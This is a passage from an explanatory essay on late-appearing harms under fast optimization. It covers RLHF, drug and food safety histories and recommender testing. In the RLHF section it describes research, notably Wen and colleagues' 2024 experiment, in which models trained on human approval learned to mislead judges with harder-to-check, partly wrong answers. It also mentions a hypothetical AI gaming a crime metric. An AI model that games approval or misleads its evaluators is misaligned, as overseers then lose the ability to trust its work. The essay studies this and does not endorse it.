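# Pacing optimization to the slowest feedback signal when some harms appear only late

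## Why fast feedback outruns slow feedback

Pacing optimization to the slowest feedback signal means changing a product or an AI system no faster than its makers can learn about the effects that take longest to appear. Ratings and sales figures arrive within days, while illness, dependence or the loss of a skill can take years to show. A team that adjusts its product every week based on ratings can therefore make it much more harmful before anyone has a reason to stop.

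In a hypothetical case, a company runs a homework helper for pupils learning algebra. Each Monday it gives half of them a new version, and each Friday it keeps whichever version the pupils rated higher. Pupils like answers that leave them less to do, so the winning version usually does slightly more of the work than the one before. Ratings climb all year. Then the pupils sit an exam without the helper and do much worse than the previous year's class. This is the first warning the company gets, and by now it has adopted about fifty versions without checking any of them against an exam, and every pupil has used the helper for a year.

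*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. It followed a North American hospital system through its first twelve months with an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Early on, planning cycles were 15% shorter and clinicians felt more confident. After a few months, clinicians began to make remarks such as "My intuition is rusting". Ehsan and colleagues call such effects asymptomatic because the usual performance figures miss them. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions with 42 staff, so it covers what people noticed about themselves and includes no measured fall in skill. Even so, the gains appeared on the dashboard months before the clinicians voiced doubts.

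### Proxies, signals and latency

Optimization here means repeatedly changing a system so that it scores higher on some measure. The measure is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The homework company wants pupils who can do algebra, but it optimizes a weekly rating.

Proxies tend to fail when they are optimized, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this as the original wording. The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes.

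Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy stops tracking its goal under optimization. One is unavoidable with any inexact proxy, because selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large gap between the proxy and the goal. Suppose the rating M captures the pupil's immediate benefit, and the goal G is that benefit minus a later loss of skill, L. Then M = G + L, so the gap is the late harm L, and picking the versions with the highest M favours high L as well as high G.

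How bad this gets depends on where the extreme scores come from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error and examines very strong selection. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero and can then turn negative, so that further optimization does damage. For the homework helper, the outcome would depend on whether the biggest jumps in rating come from better teaching or from doing the pupils' work.

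In AI, the best-known process of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works partly because people can recognize a good answer far more easily than they can write one, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. But, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes, the judgments are quick comparisons made at the time of the interaction, and they can mislead when an answer's consequences come later.

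Such a judgment is a fast signal, meaning feedback that arrives within seconds to days of an action, as clicks and repeat purchases do. A late signal is feedback about the same action that arrives only after months or years. The exam result in June mostly reflects versions that the company replaced long ago. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "myopia" for training that relies on immediate preferences and neglects their consequences. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and wellbeing, business incentives also favor immediate preferences, because retention goals and usage-based pricing reward companies for satisfying users now, and companies rarely measure the longer-run outcomes.

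Detection latency is the time from first exposure to an effective response. It has four parts:

1. the time until the harm appears;
2. the time until there are enough cases to see it;
3. the time until researchers establish its cause;
4. the time until someone acts.

A harm that appears within months can go uncorrected for years, because the wait for it to appear is only the first of several delays. In the homework case, that wait is a year. One school's bad results might just mean a weak class, so it takes bad results from several schools to raise suspicion. Then somebody has to rule out the new syllabus as the cause and persuade the company to undo its most popular improvements. Denton and colleagues describe problems at each of these later stages: studies that follow people over time do not scale well, users' many other influences make it hard to trace an outcome to a particular model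 behaviour, and any evidence generally arrives after development and rarely alters the training objective.

### Why speed turns up harmful gains

Even a slow optimizer eventually reaches the wrong result if its proxy is bad, so the claim that speed itself matters needs an argument. The software writer Hillel Wayne offers one in the essay *In Defense of Slow Feedback Loops*.

In the usual account of Goodhart's law, a team acts on a proxy, and for a while whatever raises the proxy also serves the goal. But the proxy is imperfect, so some changes raise it and hurt the goal. The team must measure again after a change to learn whether it raised the proxy, so the time a measurement takes limits how many changes the team can try. With faster measurements, the team tries and keeps more changes, including more of the harmful ones. Wayne adds that many harmful changes raise the proxy only slightly,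 and that a team measuring once a week cannot tell which of the week's changes moved the number, or by how much, unless the effect is large.

By a textbook formula, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups with the usual reliability takes about 16/*d*² people in each group. Suppose every weekly version of the homework helper raises ratings by 0.01 standard deviations and lowers algebra skill by the same amount. Detecting either effect would take 160,000 people per group. A popular product can find that many raters within days, but detecting the loss of skill would require pupils who sit the same exam a year later and whose helpers differed only in that one change, and no such groups will ever exist. Yet if fifty of these changes add up, they lower skill by half a standard deviation, which takes only 64 pupils per group to detect. The company can therefore learn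 from the exam that the year's changes did harm without knowing which of them to reverse.

Wayne calls the argument "mostly speculation" and offers no data. The essay's main example is software testing, where programmers have been replacing slow tests of many parts working together with quick tests of single parts. Wayne considers the slow tests harder to game, but does not know whether slowness itself makes them so or is just an unfortunate side effect of what does. People can also game a slow loop. Wayne imagines a team that sees its bug list once a week and writes new features as slowly as possible, since no new code means no new bugs. Wayne therefore recommends keeping the many fast loops and adding only one or two slow ones.

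The argument about the number of trials is also weaker than it seems, because more trials turn up more good changes too. The problem in the homework case is the ratio of trials to late checks, with fifty trials for each exam. A later section works through the arithmetic.

### Goals that trial and error can reach

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, reached a similar idea. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) contrasted convincing a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for her. To convince Bob, one can try many persuasion strategies and see which work, and this kind of trial and error is powerful for any goal "easily measured over short time periods". Helping Bob decide is harder to do this way, because the answer depends on what kind of society would follow and whether Bob would want it.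 Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between improving someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well. He argued that easily measured goals already have the advantage, and that machine learning will widen it by letting people search over a huge number of strategies.

This contrast combines two problems that need different remedies. Slowing down helps with the algebra exam, because its result is clear but arrives late. It does very little for the vote, because it may never be clear whether Bob chose well.

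John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes how people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. This loop breaks when they cannot see what goes wrong, and one of Wentworth's examples is leaded petrol. Engines ran more smoothly on it, but the damage was not obvious and took a long time to appear. No laboratory trial of the fuel would have revealed the damage. A test would have had to run for decades at large scale, and the public ended up being the subjects of such a test. Lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and such harm draws much less attention than deaths do.

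The example of lead in petrol is slightly oversimplified. Lead was a known poison long before refiners put it in petrol, so part of the delay came from proving the cause and acting on the proof, and effort can shorten both. In another of Wentworth's cases, someone builds a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as advertised, and never thinks to examine whether it could be used as a bomb. Waiting would not help at all there, because a late signal arrives only if somebody is looking at the right quantity.

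In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern is more hopeful about slow feedback. Gwern argues that many systems have two levels. An outer loop, such as bankruptcy or reproductive success, is slow and wasteful but tracks what matters, and it constrains an inner loop that learns fast but may be learning the wrong thing. The outer loop is slow because it carries so little information. A firm makes millions of decisions and gets back one bit, bankrupt or not, which doesn't show which decision was to blame.

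Gwern's clearest example is a DeepMind experiment with software agents that played capture the flag in teams. Within each match, the agents learned from points for flags and attacks. An agent could score many points and still lose, so after each set of matches the researchers also selected among the 30 agents by who had won, replacing weak agents with altered copies of better ones. This eventually removed any agents that had learned to score points at the expense of winning.

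That arrangement corrects the fast loop without slowing it, which is acceptable because discarding a game agent harms no one and twenty-nine others remain. Gwern notes that a large company such as Sears may take decades to die. When the inner loop acts on people, any harm it does them continues until the outer loop catches up, and if one version serves everybody, there are no others to select from.

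### How optimization can lengthen the delay

The late signal's delay, treated as fixed so far, could grow during training if Wentworth is right that some kinds of training make problems harder to see. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they stop other messages by letting the program fail silently, and the customers' experience slowly gets worse. Wentworth says RLHF has the same structure, because it trains away the faults that people notice and selects for whatever they systematically overlook. The model needs no intent to deceive, nor even much ability, since selection alone is enough to produce hidden problems.

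Some faults are easier for a rater to spot than others. Training on the rater's judgment removes the easy ones first and rewards any habit that makes the rest harder to spot. The remaining faults will mostly surface through slower channels, such as a failed exam or a sick patient. The delay measured in an early version may therefore underestimate how long faults take to surface in a later one.

An experiment supports the first half of this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then judged the models' answers, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed.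 The judges became less accurate, with their error rate on programs rising from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they approved wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The trained model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and partly wrong, yet passed every test the judges thought of.

The models had seven billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and the researchers used an ordinary training procedure without trying to produce deception. An answer key could expose the errors at once. For the programs, that key was a set of about 34 tests per problem, while the judges wrote two or three. The experiment therefore shows that training on quick approval can defeat the quick check while a more thorough check still works. One could plausibly infer that real-world harms then take longer to surface, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. Wentworth's verdict on RLHF, "uniquely terrible", goes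 further than their data, especially as he concedes that the method also fixes some problems.

### The case for trial and error

The ordinary history of technology is evidence against this argument. Cars with bad brakes crash, the makers recall them, and the next model is better. Wentworth accepts that this loop works well in most fields. Donald Hobson, in a comment on Christiano's post, expected the same of AI systems that learn by trial and error. He thought the time needed to gather data and check reliability would slow their deployment, more so after a few public failures. A system told to reduce crime might lengthen the forms for reporting it, but people would quickly catch on. Hobson thought it would need many rounds of patching before it found a method they would not notice. He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes how patching visible faults could lead to an invisible one.

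*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks why AI should be different from the many fields that make progress despite stubborn problems. It considers whether careful iteration could produce a powerful AI that reliably accepts correction. Its author puts the chance at only about 11%, so the disagreement is about whether failure is certain. Wentworth answered that the fields that progress have some way around the difficulty, such as a market in which enough customers can recognise a bad product, and that the others mostly stall or fake progress.

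Gwern compares traditional farmers with traditional healers. Farmers got regular harvests with fairly plain causes, and their methods became reasonably good, though far from the best possible. Healers had patients who often recovered unaided, and in Gwern's judgment hardly any of the healers' remedies work beyond simple things like setting bones. Both groups had centuries of trials, but the healers lacked clear results to learn from.

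Trust in trial and error therefore assumes that the harm appears before the product has spread or changed very much, that the people it hurts can tell what hurt them, and that the damage up to then is bearable. All three assumptions hold for faulty brakes, but none holds for leaded petrol. Whether they hold for the homework helper depends on how often the company releases new versions. The exam is held every year and gives a clear result, so if the company released one version a year and waited for the exam before releasing the next, it would be doing what defenders of trial and error describe.

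## Measuring how late a harm appears: drugs and food

A company that plans to wait for its slowest signal has to know how long that will take. The makers of the homework helper could look up the exam date, but most companies have no such date, and their best guide is how long earlier harms took to be discovered. Medicines and food have the longest records of this, and for several products the records are good enough to separate the four parts of detection latency.

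### What a drug trial can miss

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes trials in which the number of people taking a drug grows as evidence accumulates. Phase 1 tests the drug on 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 runs for up to two years with up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 for one to four years with 300 to 3,000. By the FDA's rough pass rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Phase 4 studies several thousand patients once the drug is on sale.

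Phase 3 produces most of the safety data, but even 3,000 people may be too few to reveal a rare harm. If the true risk of a harm is *p* per person, the chance that a trial of *n* people turns up no case is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. That chance drops to 5% when *np* reaches about 3, so a trial with no cases can't rule out a risk of up to about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients.

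With 3,000 people in the trial, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If five million people then take the drug, a harm that did not appear in the trial could still affect 5,000 of them. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would not appear in about three in four such trials, and would still affect 500 of the five million.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone in the trial took the drug and that doctors would blame the drug for a single case. They might blame it for a very unusual illness, but they won't for a heart attack in a 70-year-old. Suppose 1% of such patients have a heart attack in a year and the drug raises that to 1.5%. A one-year trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo would average 22 or 23 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group, and chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in five. To detect the effect reliably,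 the trial would need nearly 8,000 people in each group. The drug would still be causing five extra heart attacks per 1,000 users every year, five times the limit that the rule of three gives for a harm with no other cause.

A trial's length also limits what harms it can detect. E1, an international guideline for drugs used long-term against diseases that aren't life-threatening, sets minimums of 1,000 people in total, 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 people suffers a particular harm within the year, its risk could still be 3 in 100, and the result gives no information about harm that begins in the second year. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* that the guideline gives no reason for these numbers.

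Bouwman and colleagues counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for medicines against rare diseases, so even if none of them had suffered a particular harm, its risk could still be about 1 in 600 for the first group and 1 in 110 for the second. The overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on. Of the 154 ordinary medicines meant for long-term use, only 83 demonstrably met the six-month minimum, although the published assessments gave no figure for 57 others.

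### After the drug goes on sale

Much of what doctors know about a drug's dangers therefore comes from patients who take it after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, examined all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. By early 2017, 32% had had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or an FDA safety announcement. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports 123 events, including three withdrawals, and a median of 4.2 years from approval to the first event.

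Those 4.2 years run from approval to the regulator's response, so they include all four parts of the delay. They probably understate how late harms appear. The researchers followed the drugs for a median of 11.7 years, so their count could not include a harm that takes twenty years to surface. An earlier study used a longer window and found, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and that the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal reached 20% over 25 years.

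Newer figures look worse, partly because they include more kinds of safety action. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early based on preliminary measurements. Of these, 36 (69%) had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six drugs gained a boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Safety actions followed for 12 of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had ordered confirmatory studies that also examined safety, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have ordered those studies for drugs it already distrusted, but Mooghali and colleagues think that active searching may also help to find harm.

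*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured both how long harms took to be reported and how long withdrawal took after that. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the first published report of the harm, and three more years from that report to the first withdrawal in any country. Drugs whose harms were reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the report. For 71% of all the drugs, the best evidence behind the withdrawal was reports on individual patients, which suggests that nobody had run a proper study in the intervening years. Of the 462 drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country, so the date of an "effective response" depends on where the patient lives.

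### Diethylstilbestrol

Median delays don't show how differently the parts of the delay can combine. From about 1940, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that the drug reached 5 to 10 million American mothers and children. *What is DES?* reports that about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed clear cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, usually between the ages of 15 and 25.

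Suppose 3,000 pregnant women had taken DES in a trial. They would have had about 1,500 daughters, of whom we would expect one or two to develop the cancer. There is a 22% chance that none would have, and the researchers would have needed to follow the daughters for about twenty years to find out.

Once patients began to appear in one place, researchers found the cause quickly. Breast Cancer Prevention Partners' *Diethylstilbestrol (DES)* cites the two key papers. In 1970 Arthur Herbst and Robert Scully described seven adolescents with vaginal cancer, and in 1971 Herbst and two other colleagues linked the disease to DES. Seven of their eight patients' mothers had taken the drug, compared with none of 32 mothers in a comparison group. Eight cases were enough because the cancer was almost unheard of at that age. The FDA told doctors the same year to stop giving DES to pregnant women, but European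 doctors went on prescribing it until 1978.

Researchers measured the more common harms later. By the age of 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of other women, and 53% had given birth prematurely, compared with 18%. These harms affected hundreds of times as many women as the cancer did. But infertility has many causes, and a doctor treating an infertile woman has no particular reason to ask what her mother took in 1950, so nobody looked for a link to the drug until a rare and unusual cancer appeared.

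Most of this suffering could have been avoided without knowing about the cancer. In 1953 a trial at the University of Chicago found that DES did nothing to prevent complications of pregnancy. The oldest daughters were then about twelve, and nobody could have known what would happen to them. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* recounts that doctors overlooked the result because they believed so firmly in the theory behind the drug. Pregnant women went on taking DES for another 18 years. A maker who cannot yet check for late harm can at least check that the early benefit is real.

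### Thalidomide

The harm from thalidomide took about eight months to appear. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold it from 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and it spread to more than 46 countries. It damages the fetus if the mother takes it between about the 20th and 36th day of pregnancy, when a single tablet can be enough, according to *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy*.

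*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) dates the first isolated case of harm from thalidomide to 1956. The German doctor Widukind Lenz raised his suspicion of the drug at a conference on 18 November 1961. A newspaper printed the story on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* records that some 10,000 affected children had been born by the time most other countries had withdrawn it.

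Nearly all of the delay was the time it took to connect the births with the drug, and a bigger trial would not have shortened it. If forty women had taken thalidomide in the dangerous weeks and all had healthy babies, the rule of three would have put the risk below about 8%, and the real risk was well above that. A tiny study of women who took the drug in those weeks would have been enough to reveal the harm, but nobody ran one before the drug went on sale.

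In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide until she had better data on its safety. Coca and colleagues write that the country therefore had no victims, but Weingartner (2026), in *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits*, reports that doctors there gave the drug to pregnant patients without telling them and without FDA approval. An official count of zero is weak evidence of safety if nobody has looked for victims. In Spain, the authorities denied for more than thirty years that anyone had sold the drug, though estimates now run from 1,500 to 3,000 affected newborns.

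### Rofecoxib

There was an early warning about rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx. It went on sale in May 1999, and by June 2000 the FDA had the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. About 0.5% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. The investigators suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart, but they could not test this because the trial had no placebo group. The explanation was unlikely, because naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

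*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* describes what happened next. Rofecoxib's label gained a heart warning in April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe showed more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug. Establishing the cause, the third part of the delay, had taken more than four of the drug's five years on the market.

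More than 80 million people took rofecoxib in those five years. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, multiply that figure by APPROVe's excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases. This is surely too high, because many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks, and in the same study the risk rose only after three months of continuous use.

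Doctors' reports are a poor way to detect a harm like this one, because heart attacks are common at the age when people have arthritis. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried medical records instead. For 3,218 British rofecoxib users with a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with use some months earlier. This method could detect the link two years after launch, while a comparison with similar patients who had stayed well took three years. But the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator who scanned thousands of such pairs would also find false alarms. VIGOR had already produced evidence of the harm after one year, so the records would have confirmed what the FDA had good reason to suspect.

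### Food that sells within weeks

A shopper knows within seconds whether a biscuit tastes good, and the maker knows within weeks whether she bought another packet. Diabetes or heart disease may follow decades later. By then she has eaten thousands of different products, and the maker's sales figures don't link her illness to its biscuits.

Taste is itself a proxy for nourishment. For most of human history, rich food was scarce and people who liked it were better nourished, so evolution left us with a strong liking for sugar and fat. Biologists use the word *superstimulus* for an artificial object that triggers an inherited response more strongly than the natural one does. The biologist Niko Tinbergen, for example, found that birds would rather sit on oversized, boldly marked dummy eggs than on their own. Food companies can search for superstimuli systematically. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven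 epidemics* (Rimányi, Quick and colleagues, 2024) describes how company scientists looked for the "bliss point", the mix of sugar, salt and fat that would get people to eat the most. When official advice turned against fat in 1977, manufacturers brought out low-fat treats full of sugar.

Trans fats show how long such a product can stay on the market. In the early 1900s, chemists learned to turn cheap vegetable oil into a solid fat by adding hydrogen. Crisco, a cooking fat made this way, went on sale in the United States in 1911. The fat kept well and gave pastry a pleasant texture, but the process also created trans fats. The biochemist Fred Kummerow had raised concerns about them by 1957, but feeding studies over the following decades gave conflicting results. In 1990, the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan fed 59 people three different diets for three weeks each and found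 that trans fats raised harmful cholesterol and lowered the protective kind. Three years later, a large study of American nurses linked trans fats to heart disease.

Denmark limited trans fats in 2003. The FDA required them on labels from 2006, ruled in 2015 that the oils containing them were no longer recognized as safe, and gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using them. That deadline came 107 years after Crisco was introduced and 28 years after a result that had taken only weeks of feeding to obtain. Heart disease develops slowly, but the other parts of the delay took up most of the century. Because heart disease was already the most common cause of death, the harm never appeared as a cluster of strange cases and, as with leaded petrol, was hard to distinguish from problems that were already common.

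Ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, may be the next case. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a hospital ward for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals offered were matched for calories, sugar, fat and fiber. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and they lost 0.9 kilograms on the minimally processed one. The trial was small and short, and it measured weight rather than disease, but it showed that at least one step towards harm can be detected within two weeks.

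In a longer British trial, published in 2025, Samuel Dicken and colleagues put 55 adults on a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets followed official nutrition advice. People lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed one (2.1% against 1.1%). This suggests that processing matters, but also that a well-chosen ultra-processed diet need not make people heavier. The evidence on disease still comes mostly from observational studies. A series in *The Lancet* in November 2025 counted 104 long-term studies, 92 of which linked ultra-processed food to a higher risk of at least one chronic disease or of early death. However, people who eat a lot of it differ from others in income and habits, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of those differences.

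Governments have begun to act before this is settled. In October 2025 California became the first US state to define ultra-processed food in law, and it will phase the products it judges most harmful out of school meals by 2035. The US dietary guidelines of January 2026 advise people to avoid highly processed food.

### From suspicion to falling sales

Rimányi and colleagues compared the delays for cigarettes, sugar and prescription opioids in the United States. They call these market-driven epidemics, in which companies aggressively market a harmful product, play down the harm and fight attempts to limit it.

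The physician Isaac Adler gave the first serious warning about cigarettes in a 1912 book. Proof came 42 years later, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that, among more than 24,000 British doctors, deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Cigarette sales peaked between 1961 and 1963, about fifty years after Adler's book. Rural doctors warned the maker of OxyContin about overdoses in 1997, and opioid prescriptions peaked 14 years later, in 2011, when the US public health agency declared an epidemic.

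Sugar is a less clear case. In 1957 the British scientist John Yudkin argued that sugar causes heart disease. American consumption peaked in 1999 and was already falling by the mid-2000s, when Rimányi and colleagues say the harm was proven. They cite a trial of 48,835 women, but that trial tested a low-fat diet, so it is weaker evidence about sugar than a direct test would be.

Industry's share of the blame for this delay varied by product. Tobacco companies' private research had linked smoking to cancer by 1953, and in 1954 they set up a body to fund studies that would stir up controversy. Sales then rose for nearly another decade. But most of the 42 years before the proof passed because researchers lacked methods for studying chronic disease, which honesty from the companies would not have supplied. Industry caused a larger share of the delay with opioids, because overdoses come quickly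 and the maker had credible warnings within about a year of launch. Its executives told Congress in 2001 that they had no data suggesting misuse. Industry money also made the evidence on sugar less clear. In one review, 33 of 34 independent studies found harm from sugary drinks, compared with 1 of 26 industry-funded studies.

We can't estimate the general effect of company resistance from these three histories. Rimányi and colleagues include company resistance in their definition of a market-driven epidemic, so they have no cooperative companies for comparison. They also chose only products whose use eventually fell. Including harms that nobody has yet acted on would make the delays longer.

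A late response may also fail to undo the harm. Opioid prescriptions fell by 62% between 2011 and 2022, but deaths kept rising, as many people who were already addicted moved to heroin and then fentanyl. Taking the product away at the start, rather than fourteen years later, would have prevented the addiction.

### What each market checks, and what checking costs

A drug company must show evidence before it sells a drug, and regulators keep collecting reports afterwards. Neither is true of most food. American law lets a company decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and use it without the FDA's approval. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the agency to look into closing that route. Even if the FDA closes it, nobody has to test a recipe that combines permitted ingredients, though companies adjust recipes to improve sales. Reporting systems for food are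 built to catch poisonings and allergic reactions, which appear quickly. Nobody routinely links what people bought to the diseases they develop twenty years later.

Not everything should go through drug-style trials, because people also die while good drugs wait for approval. These deaths are less visible than deaths from side effects, since the victims usually never know the drug existed. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) tried to count both kinds of harm after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened its reviews. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later turned out to be unsafe took away at most 56,000.

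The law shortened the time the FDA spent reading the evidence, and left the trials as long as before. Waiting in a queue protects nobody, because it produces no new information. Consistent with this, Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events that other drugs had. Easy cases probably get quick reviews, so the speed itself may not have made them safer. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, or through the accelerated route, had more events. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* describes a separate study of 382 drugs, in which those on any of the FDA's faster routes had a 48% higher rate of changes to the most serious parts of the label. A faster route may still be worth the risk for a patient who will otherwise die within a year.

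Caution can also apply to how fast a product spreads after approval. Merck advertised rofecoxib heavily to the public, and hundreds of thousands of patients sought and received prescriptions after seeing the television advertisements. The physician Richard Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, proposed banning such advertising for a new drug's first two years. With such a ban, people with a strong need could still have got rofecoxib from their doctors in 1999, but far fewer people overall would have been taking it when VIGOR's results came in.

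The table divides each history into the four parts of detection latency. The biological delays for cigarettes, sugar and trans fats are rough estimates, because nobody can date the first case.

| Product and start of US or first sale | Until the harm appears | Until there are enough cases to raise suspicion | Until the cause is established | Until someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, about 1940 | 15–25 years after birth, for the cancer | 1970, seven patients | 1971 | US 1971; Europe 1978 |
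| Thalidomide, 1957 | About 8 months | November 1961 | Late 1961 to early 1962 | Germany, 9 days after Lenz's warning; elsewhere up to 1963 |
| Rofecoxib, 1999 | Months of continuous use | 2000, VIGOR trial | September 2004, APPROVe trial | The same month |
| OxyContin, 1996 | Within about a year | 1997, rural doctors' warnings | 2011 | Prescriptions fall after 2011 |
| Cigarettes, mass sale from the late 1800s | Decades | 1912 | 1954 | Sales fall after 1963 |
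| Sugar, no clear start | Years to decades | 1957 | Mid-2000s, on disputed evidence | Consumption falls after 1999, before the proof |
| Trans fats, 1911 | Decades for disease; 3 weeks for cholesterol | No visible cluster; concern by 1957 | 1990–1993 | Denmark 2003; US 2018 |

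## Checking engagement against long-run value in recommender systems

A company that runs a social feed has much better records for detecting late harms than a biscuit maker, which cannot connect its sales figures to a customer's diabetes. The company logs what each user sees and does for years, and it can give different users different versions of the feed. Yet it usually decides after about two weeks whether to keep a change.

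### How companies tune a feed

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, and in what order. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how this works, based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. A model predicts how likely the user is to click on each item, reply to it or share it, and how long they will watch. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights, the formula might be

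score = P(click) + 5 × P(reply) + 0.1 × (expected minutes of watching)

and the user sees the items with the highest scores first. Real formulas often have hundreds of extra terms. Most of the predictions concern engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, and engineers tune the feed by changing the weights or adding new predictions.

Platforms test whether a change worked with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare how much the two groups click, watch and come back. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of specialists from 15 platforms. Companies with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. A company that runs 10,000 a year starts about 380 other tests during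 a single two-week test.

### What two weeks leaves out

When a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on how many people open the app each day takes about a month to reach half its final size, according to Sigerson and colleagues. If the effect approaches that final size exponentially, a two-week test would show only about 28% of it.

Habits and boredom also take time to develop. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) model boredom using predator-prey equations from ecology, with usage as the predator and the user's interest as the prey. Usage grows while interest is high, but it also wears that interest down. In the model, usage drops only some time after interest has run out, so a company that tracks only usage learns of the lost interest late. Well-timed breaks let interest recover and can raise usage in the long run, though Saig and Rosenfeld have tested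 this only on partly simulated data.

A click log records which videos a user watched, but not whether she later wished she had gone to bed instead. Few people quit during a two-week test, and someone who pays monthly may not have to decide whether to cancel until the test is over.

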